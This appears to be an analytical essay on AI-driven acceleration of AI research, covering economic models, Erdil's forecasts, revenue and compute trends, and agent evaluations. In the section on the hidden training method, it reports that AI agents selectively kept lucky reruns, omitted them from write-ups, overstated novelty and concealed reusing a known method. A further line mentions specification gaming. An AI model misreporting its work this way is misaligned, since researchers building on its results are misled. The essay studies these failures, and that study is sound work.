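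Benzell set the compute required for full automation to the most pessimistic value the website allows and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. This is a more serious problem than an implausible default, because it suggests that no permitted value for that assumption would bring growth in the early years close to normal.

He also objected to using the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, such as trimming a hedge and pouring a latte. Most jobs may be fairly easy to do without for a while, but a few essential ones could hold back everything else, and an average elasticity doesn't reflect those few. Benzell therefore recommended setting it low, though the table above shows that large gains remain possible even at the lowest setting.

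Benzell would have preferred to let users set the saving rate. The model's planner sets it by weighing present against future consumption, but in reality it depends on government deficits and on who receives the income from AI. He also doubted that spending alone could produce better research if talented researchers are scarce. Fradkin thought there were plenty of talented people whose abilities were unused, but that it would be hard to persuade them to switch to AI.

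Both economists thought the model was too pessimistic in one respect, because AI in the model never invents anything outside its own field or makes existing factories more efficient. They still thought GATE was a useful way for economists and technologists to find out where they disagree.

Greenblatt, a reviewer who takes an explosion more seriously, thought GATE's assumptions amounted to ignoring AI systems that work faster or better than people. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was slower than his median expectation. He also noted that GATE does not separate the compute for experiments from the compute for training and running models. His objections are compatible with Benzell's, because AI could improve very quickly inside a lab while houses, mines and hospitals changed slowly. GATE links the two kinds of change too closely to represent that case.

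### The default path and AI investment in 2026

The planner invests far more in AI in the first year than the world actually did. In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, it invests $25 trillion in 2025, about 24 percent of world output. Adding investor uncertainty and the weaker effect of research spending reduces this to about $16 trillion, or about 15 percent.

Actual spending has grown quickly but remains tiny by comparison. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. More than 600 companies would have to spend at that rate to reach $25 trillion a year. The comparison is rough because much of Anthropic's money goes to renting chips, while the model counts the cost of building them, but accounting differences could not explain a gap this large.

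Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. World wages total about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward even slightly could justify an enormous investment. They also recognised that investors might know something the model leaves out, such as future regulation or the cost of robots, and said they could not identify the main cause of the gap.

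I think the gap is due more to how GATE models its planner than to investors. Unlike any real investor, the planner knows that full automation is coming, owns all of its benefits and can redirect a quarter of the world's output at once. GATE's early growth depends on that initial rush of spending, so without it, the model's dates for rapid growth lose most of their support. The loop could still work with slower investment. Chips would accumulate more gradually, and AI companies would have to earn or borrow the money for each expansion before automation could pay for the next.

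## Ege Erdil's 10 percent forecast and how its assumptions have fared

In April 2025, a month after Epoch announced GATE, the model's lead author estimated the likelihood of the feedback loop that it leaves out. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave about a 10 percent chance that at some point in the following decade, to April 2035, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute grew no more than twofold.

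### What would count as a hit

The efficiency gain in the forecast event depends on the normal pace of progress. If software usually makes training 3 times as efficient each year, three months at ten times that pace would make it about 16 times as efficient. If the usual gain is 10 times a year, Ho's later best guess, three months at ten times the normal pace would bring a gain of about 316 times, and six months would bring the 100,000-fold gain that Davidson requires for an explosion. The forecast event could therefore happen and still fall well short of Davidson's threshold. But even the smallest of these gains is larger than the tenfold improvement that Erdil and Barnett thought the loop would not reach.

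Without the condition on compute, the boom in chip production that Erdil expected from broad automation could also produce a hit. The condition is fairly loose, though, since doubling in three months means growing 16-fold in a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. A company whose compute grew 4-fold a year would take six months to double it, so a burst of a few months could count even if the company kept buying chips at its usual rate.

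### Where the 10 percent comes from

Erdil gave three reasons to doubt the loop. He thought that an AI researcher's job would be hard to automate, that research needs experimental compute and data, and that many software gains appear only at large scale. He called these arguments "not very strong" and thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if they failed. His 10 percent forecast therefore implies about a 20 percent chance that they fail.

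That doesn't require much confidence in each argument. If the three were independent and equally strong, each would need about a 40 percent chance of being right. Two of them concern compute, so they overlap, and he presumably gave each a somewhat higher chance.

Erdil's 10 percent figure was also low because he expected automation to take a long time. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 20 years away, with about a 30 percent chance of it happening within 10, and he did not expect AI research to be much easier to automate. His forecast therefore implied that the self-improvement loop probably would not start by 2035. Assuming the loop requires roughly the same abilities as remote work, 10 percent overall implies about a one-in-three chance of a burst if those abilities arrive in time.

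### The range of views at Epoch

Epoch researchers disagreed widely about timelines. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast Epoch released in March 2025, Erdil and Barnett debated when AI would transform the economy. Barnett thought that Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch and that his own might be the shortest, with Ho's close to his.

Erdil and Barnett compared forecasts for when economic growth would exceed 5 percent for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. For growth above 30 percent, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that cheap, human-level AI would cause such growth.

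Much of the disagreement was about how many abilities AI still lacked. Barnett pointed out that AI had acquired game playing, language and mathematical reasoning in about ten years, and that perhaps only a few such abilities remained. Erdil replied that those advances had taken a compute increase of nine orders of magnitude, while he expected only a little over three more by 2030. That might be enough for one more ability, but he doubted it would be agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt when something unexpected happens. He gave the example of Anthropic's Claude playing *Pokémon*, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave even with knowledge of the published walkthroughs.

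Erdil and Barnett disagreed much less about the software loop than about timelines. Both stressed the need for experiments and for broad automation, which Barnett called "a standard Epochean view". Erdil compared adding researchers to adding Napoleons to an army. One might be worth 40,000 soldiers, as the Duke of Wellington reportedly said, but ten would not be worth 400,000. Barnett had shorter timelines for reasons other than a software explosion, so evidence for shorter timelines isn't automatically evidence for the loop.

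Erdil had already shortened his timeline. In the debate, he estimated that AI capable of doing any remote job was about 30 years away, down from his November 2023 estimate of 40 years. In an essay a month after the debate, he estimated that full automation of remote work was 20 years away, though the two questions differ slightly.

News about revenue had changed his views the most. In 2023 he had expected the leading labs to take about ten years to reach $30 billion or $100 billion each in annual revenue. By the time of the debate, he expected this to happen in 2028 or 2029.

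### Extrapolating revenue to $20 trillion

Revenue was also his main tool for forecasting automation. He first estimated the value of remote work worldwide. Labour receives about 60 percent of US output, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46 percent of wages, so remote work in the US is worth about $7.4 trillion a year. The US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the global figure would be roughly $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because fewer jobs in other countries can be done from home.

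He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. He chose Nvidia because it publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to most of the industry. If its revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach that level in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 its growth had been closer to linear, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. Linear growth would take centuries to reach that level, which he thought was clearly too pessimistic.

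He preferred a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30 percent each time revenue doubled. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has since doubled at most twice, adjusted for inflation.

The table is a rough reconstruction. The middle column assumes that seven doublings remained in early 2025, and the last column starts from Nvidia's annualised revenue in late 2026. In the first two rows, the first doubling takes a year.

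| Path of Nvidia's revenue | Years to $20 trillion from early 2025 | Years to $20 trillion from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 7 | 5.4 |
| Growth rate falls 30% with each doubling | 26 | 14 |
| Rises by $80 billion a year | about 250 | about 240 |

On the middle path, delaying the start of the slowdown by less than two years moves the date from around 2051 to around 2041.

### Revenue in 2026

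The slowdown has not happened so far. Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue doubled in a year, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. This is in line with the path Erdil thought unrealistic. Annualised revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter, about three times the straight-line trend.

Nvidia's growth may soon slow. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company projects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a 12 percent rise, following a 20 percent rise the quarter before. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), the company expects to grow by about 75 percent in its next fiscal year. Reducing a growth rate of 103 percent by 30 percent gives 72 percent, so Nvidia's outlook resembles Erdil's slowdown with a later start.

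Nvidia's revenue compares poorly with wages, because it reflects what companies spend on chips before they know what the chips will earn. AI companies' revenue is closer to what customers pay for AI's work, and it has exceeded Erdil's expectations by more. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of that year and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. Anthropic alone had reportedly reached $65 billion, well above the lower of the two levels Erdil had expected in 2028 or 2029. The combined figure is slightly inconsistent, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

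Erdil wrote that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years. In the first year and a half, revenue grew much faster than that. You and Bye cite estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market. Starting from $200 billion, revenue would reach $20 trillion in six to seven years if it doubled every year, and in a little over four if it tripled.

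You and Bye do not consider such extrapolations reasonable forecasts. Coding agents may have caused a temporary jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023, and growth showed signs of slowing during 2026. The two companies' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

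### Revenue per chip

Erdil also estimated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, a unit that measures chips by their speed relative to Nvidia's H100. This was close to world output per person, so he concluded that AI systems were not yet far more productive than a typical worker. The figure had stayed roughly constant since ChatGPT's release because revenue had grown only about as fast as the supply of chips. He saw no reason to expect it to rise dramatically before broad automation, and would not have been surprised if it fell.

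His level still looks about right. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's stock passed 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Dividing the industry's $175 billion in June by that stock gives just under $12,000 per H100 equivalent, and the true figure is lower because companies installed more chips between January and June.

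OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue rose 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If their compute spending grew at its usual rate of 3 to 4 times a year, it rose only 2- to 2.5-fold in that time, so each dollar of compute brought in at least 40 percent more revenue. Customers also seem willing to pay more for chips. The Dwarkesh Podcast reported in 2026 that the rental price of some of Nvidia's newest chips had risen 40 percent since February, and argued that smarter models will earn more from the same hardware. It calculated that an H100 able to do a human software engineer's job should rent for 15 times the current price, although this assumes that adding millions of engineers would not reduce the value of each one.

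Erdil expected something like this once AI had automated the economy, but not so early. A shortage of chips could explain part of the rise, and eight months of unusually fast growth may not last. Still, the early evidence is against this assumption, which is the one in his essay that most directly concerns what better models can do with limited hardware.

### Growth in compute

Erdil made a second estimate of when AI might overtake human work by comparing chips with brains. He assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the first AI systems to automate remote work would need at least as much compute as the people they replaced. He calculated that in 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year could buy chips capable of 10²⁶ operations a second, about ten times the total for all human brains.

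Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second at the end of 2024, so reaching 10²⁶ in 20 years would require average growth of about 66 percent a year. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 could perform about 1.5 × 10²², nearly four times as many. That total includes other companies' chips, but even if they supplied a third of it, Nvidia's capacity would still have grown 2.5-fold in about a year.

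This is less of a miss than the revenue figures, because Erdil expected growth to start fast and slow down later. Epoch AI gives a good reason why it might slow. The leading labs have increased their compute faster than the world's total compute has grown, and they can't keep doing so once they use most of the world's chips. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so making the total grow faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

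### Timelines or the loop

Most of what exceeded Erdil's expectations is evidence about timelines. Revenue reflects how useful AI has become and may help predict when AI will be able to do research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use it as one way to forecast when AI will automate coding, though they prefer measurements of how much AI speeds up engineers. But revenue doesn't measure the returns to research or how easily researchers can replace experiments. Much of it also pays for chips, so progress on a fixed stock of compute becomes less relevant to what companies will do.

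Automating research earlier would still raise the chance of a burst by 2035. If the chance of automating research in time rose from 30 to 50 percent, and the chance of a burst after that stayed at one-third, Erdil's forecast would rise from 10 to about 17 percent.

What Erdil forecast has not come close to happening yet. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's compute has also been growing quickly.

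### The November 2026 revision

Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a much higher probability in November 2026. In a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years at 10 to 20 percent. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises Erdil's view as around 20 percent before 2029.

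He described the event loosely, as perhaps ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of compute, which is twenty times the normal pace. The new forecast therefore gives at least as high a probability to a larger speed-up, in less than a third of the time. If the probability is spread evenly over each period, the chance per year is three to seven times what it was in 2025.

His median date for full automation moved less, from about 2045 (for remote work) to 2040, so a general shift towards shorter timelines probably does not explain the whole revision. He seems to have become more open to the idea that AI research could take off well before most other work, although he still thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence.

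He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop. In the 2025 debate, he said that competence at unfamiliar *Pokémon* games would change his mind more than revenue growth would.

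## Whether AI can do an AI researcher's job

One of Erdil's three reasons for doubting the software loop was that an AI researcher's job would be hard to automate. He and Barnett argued this more fully in their 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They said research needs so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. They therefore expected AI to take over much ordinary work before it fully took over research.

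### Whether other jobs would go first

Erdil and Barnett took their evidence from O\*NET, a US government survey that lists the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. They judged which of 14 tasks of medical scientists needed only abstract reasoning, in which they included coding, writing and mathematics. Six of the 14 qualified, including only one of the five that the survey ranks as most important. The focus on the top five exaggerates the result, because the six tasks still have a 40 percent share when all 14 are weighted by importance, compared with 43 percent unweighted.

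The Epoch AI researchers had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether they needed only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or someone physically present. They concluded that much of research is hands-on or needs "advanced agency", such as the ability to carry out a long, complicated project.

Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research. At least three of the eight tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought reasoning could not do are laboratory work: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating instruments such as electron microscopes. AI researchers do none of this work, and they spend much of their time coding, which Erdil and Barnett counted as reasoning. But the list also includes planning studies, developing new methods and investigating the causes of disease. These tasks have close counterparts in AI research, to which the argument also applies.

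Their expected order of automation is harder to defend. In his revenue forecast, Erdil used a figure of 46 percent for the share of US wages earned in jobs that people can do from home. An AI that could do everything on a computer, including AI research, might still leave more than half of paid work to people. A more plausible version of their claim is that an AI able to do all of an AI researcher's job could also do most other computer work.

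### What the job consists of

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spent their time. They described planning and coming up with hypotheses as vital but fairly quick. Coding and debugging took much longer, even for senior researchers who managed teams.

All eight participants expected engineering to drive automation over the next five years, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one called a 20 to 50 percent gain in productivity an extremely optimistic upper limit. The other four were in between. Two years later, the optimists' predictions look the most accurate.

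In the interviews, researchers named reliability, open-ended planning, long-context reasoning, deep reasoning and novelty as the main obstacles that would remain. On reliability, one pointed out that if an agent tries a new architecture and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. An unreliable agent can therefore use up an experiment without teaching the researcher anything.

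O\*NET is too vague to track any of this. Its entry for computer research scientists starts with analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. In June 2026, Denain, Joe Kwon and Ho proposed a more detailed list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It divides the work of a leading lab into over sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running models, analysing results and communicating them.

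The three researchers rated how far current AI automated each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They were unsure which tasks AI would have to master to start an explosion, because AI systems may not need to do some human tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

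In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into the categories on Epoch's list. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output.

The amount of output is a misleading measure of planning, because deciding which project to stop takes far fewer words than writing the project's code. But OpenAI also wrote that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is consistent with planning's small share of output.

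### The hidden training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI can complete a research project from idea to result, which none of these measures shows. They asked AI agents to come up with an invention that people had already made but the models had never seen.

The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced. When language models are trained to solve problems with checkable answers, they usually receive only a score after each attempt, which gives them little help in working out which step went wrong. Many tasks provide more information, such as the error message from a program that crashed. In SDPO, a copy of the model that can see this feedback acts as a teacher for the model that made the attempt.

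Owen and Bye asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop any new post-training technique, not necessarily SDPO, that beat a strong existing baseline. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, or eight chips running for about 16 days, and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide what to try next. Each agent's score was its improvement over the baseline divided by SDPO's improvement.

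Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no useful improvement, and Owen's full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), puts its gain at 2 percent.

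Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the ones that scored well. The best of ten identical runs will on average score about one and a half standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can easily appear to work. The transcripts show both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up omitted its own reruns. Both also described their methods as more novel than they were and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

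False reports of success are worse than the reliability problem in the 2024 interviews, because a researcher who receives one may build on it. In a fully automated lab, that researcher would be another AI. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the agents' work carefully.

Two newer models then attempted the task, but both had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. It had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given, but did not mention the method in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. The one substantive change it presented as new contributed little to its score. Neither model fully matched the human result, and Owen and Bye reported that giving a model the paper's text was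 not enough to match it either.

The last finding suggests that a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. Getting a promising method to work takes more than getting code to run, because a researcher has to decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong, the settings are wrong or there is a subtle bug. *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 AI research tasks, found a similar weakness in models from 2025, which did fairly well when the work was mostly coding but struggled when an algorithm was easy to break.

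The comparison with SDPO is demanding because Owen and Bye compared two AI agents with a successful paper, and most ideas researchers try don't lead to a method as good. A fairer test of whether AI can replace a typical researcher would give human teams the same task, chips and time, and many of those teams might score well below 100 percent. One invention is also too small a sample to show how the models would do in other parts of AI research. But these objections don't excuse the misleading write-ups or explain why models that knew the answer still fell short.

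### Research questions without a fixed score

Sol and Fable 5 had a number to improve, but the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did not. The researchers gave them the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. According to *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the agents had six days, a virtual machine, GPUs and thousands of dollars' worth of compute.

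The original researchers then scored the agents' two papers by the conference's standards, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had handled all the engineering on their own but made almost no progress on the research questions.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents failed because they misjudged what would be good enough to publish, stuck with unpromising approaches, lost track of their resources, drifted from their instructions, and responded unimaginatively when a study's design turned out to be flawed. None of these is a coding problem. *InnovatorBench* had also found poor resource management in the older models, so better coding does not seem to have fixed it.

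Two papers is a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to impress with a different answer. But scores of 1 or 2 are so low that this bias probably made little difference. The more serious limit is that conference reviewers reward a clear argument and an interesting question, while a lab mostly wants a better next model, so an agent that writes poor papers could still be useful to a lab.

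### Nearly half of the shorter tasks

The figures from inside OpenAI look much more favourable. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Engineering itself is only partly automated. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex inference code, which runs a trained model.

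The 46 percent is also a share of only the *delegated* tasks, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) correctly reports, and researchers presumably delegate what they think an agent might manage. The rise from 23 percent understates the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the kinds of task that agents fail.

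For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it used a similar method in November, that would favour work with easily checked results, which is also the work AI does best.

Whole projects are much harder than single tasks. If a project needed five of these tasks in a row, with independent chances of success and nobody to correct mistakes, agents would finish it only about 2 percent of the time. At the March rate, they would have finished it less than 0.1 percent of the time. If they succeeded at each task 95 percent of the time, they would finish the project 77 percent of the time, so agents could seem to need constant help for a long time and then quite suddenly become able to finish projects alone.

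OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its AI had completed successfully in the previous six months. The company still said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 a day by October. Spending on this scale is good evidence that agents do valuable work, though OpenAI pays less than list price because it makes its own models.

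### Engineering without invention

These results are consistent with each other if AI is much better at research work that can be specified and checked than at deciding what is worth doing. An engineer speeding up a piece of code knows what counts as success and can test each attempt in minutes. Someone trying to invent a training method may wait days for a noisy result and then have to decide whether to continue.

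AI systems don't lack inventiveness in general, since they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem mentioned earlier. But an AI can check a proof step by step without running an experiment, so it can discard many bad attempts with little compute. A lab can't do the same with training methods unless small, quick experiments reliably predict what will work.

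AI also does well at research contests with a fixed score and a fast test. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* calls Anthropic's model the state of the art at training a small image classifier as quickly as possible on one chip, and at exploiting loopholes in its instructions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) estimates, on what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could advance such problems by about a month of professional effort before they stopped making progress and needed a stronger model or better supporting software. It also says that adding a second agent helps less than adding a second person, because both agents pick the same easy improvements.

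If AI can do only the engineering, its effect on the loop depends on how much of a research project is engineering. Amdahl's law, described earlier for teams of agents, gives the speed-up when AI does part of the work faster and people do the rest at their usual pace:

| Share of project time AI can take over | AI works 10× faster | AI works 100× faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
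| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |

The researchers interviewed in 2024 spent relatively little time on planning, which supports the case for a large speed-up. If planning takes 5 percent of a project's time, automating the rest could let people finish projects up to 20 times as fast. But people would also have to check the agents' work. If checking takes a tenth as long as the original project did, the maximum speed-up falls from 20 times to less than 7.

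These figures cover only working time. Experiments still take just as long, and a lab that finishes its coding sooner will want to run more of them. By August, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher had already reached a record, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. Automating engineering alone is therefore likely to make compute scarce sooner.

Kirgis and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on their study. If the remaining bottlenecks are hard to remove, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that suit AI would do little for the overall pace, but progress could speed up dramatically if they are easy to remove.

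A lab that automated its engineering but still relied on people to invent methods could progress faster than before, and METR's estimate that Anthropic is moving at about twice its old pace is compatible with this. But the feedback is weak, because each better model speeds up the engineering while the same people still choose the projects. The speed-up therefore approaches a limit. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to take over a growing share of the work people still do. Once it can invent methods and judge them reliably, human time no longer sets the limit, and the outcome depends on the returns to research, how many experiments the lab can run and how much work can be done in parallel.

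It is hard to judge from the October experiment how long that will take, because its two main models were no longer the newest when Owen and Bye published it. They wrote that progress had been exceptionally fast and that recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier. The title of METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also describes fast progress and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

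So far, AI has not automated ordinary office work before research. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet do its staff's jobs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the models in a November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index, and none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee. This supports the idea that research and other computer work require many of the same abilities that AI still lacks.

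Even if those abilities arrive together, AI labs have reasons to use them on their own research first. They have the newest models before anyone else, their staff know how to use them, and they are already willing to spend thousands of dollars a day on agents for a single researcher. Most other employers will take longer to adopt the models. The software loop could then begin before broad automation had paid for many more chips, when a shortage of compute would matter most.

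## What the pace of AI progress in 2026 shows about the feedback

A software-only loop is supposed to run on a fixed stock of chips, but Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Computing power has grown faster than spending because chips have also become cheaper. Progress in 2026 came from both AI assistance and extra chips, so any sign of feedback has to be in the progress that the extra chips don't explain.

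That allowance is large, since compute supplied about three-quarters of the growth in research inputs after 2022, by Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI. But steady growth in compute does not explain why progress would speed up. To speed up progress, a lab needs faster growth in compute, a better use for its existing compute, or a new source of research effort such as AI.

### OpenAI's loss record

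The most dramatic evidence of a speed-up comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

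Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

A rough calculation shows how much of this break could come from more compute. If the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks with compute C as C^(−0.093), the exponent Gundlach and colleagues fitted for Transformers, then steady growth in compute lowers loss more and more slowly. A lab that kept to its old compute trend would therefore not see a break like this one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest possible loss on its code, so the table gives results for three assumed values.

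| Lowest possible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute, 2022 to early 2026 | Yearly growth since February 2026 | Total growth from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× | 8× | 7× |
| 0.4 | 1.6× | 56× | 42× |
| 0.6 | 2.1× | 2,700× | 1,200× |

Assuming a lowest loss of 0.4, effective compute has been growing 56-fold a year. If the compute in OpenAI's largest training runs grew 3-fold, in line with its spending, software would account for the remaining factor of 19. If OpenAI instead used chips it already had to make its runs ten times larger, software would account for a factor of 6.

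The earlier period looks just as strange, because effective compute for pretraining grew more slowly than OpenAI's spending on compute. It grew at most about 2-fold a year, even though better algorithms should have made it grow faster than spending. OpenAI was evidently using its extra chips for other things, or its large training runs were going badly.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived at about the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. The company could then have fixed its problems, applied everything its staff had learned and made use of chips it had accumulated. The last column of the table supports this. Getting from GPT-4 to a loss of 0.76 took roughly three and a half years. In that time, 3-fold yearly growth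 in compute multiplies to 47-fold, enough to explain the whole improvement in the first two rows. In the third, software has to contribute about 2.5-fold a year, which is an ordinary rate. Only a lowest loss above about 0.6 would make the period as a whole look unusually fast.

The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

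Loss leaves out a great deal of progress in any case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's models improved a lot during the years when their loss barely changed, so a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

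### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic's progress more directly, from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

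The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

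METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Even so, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

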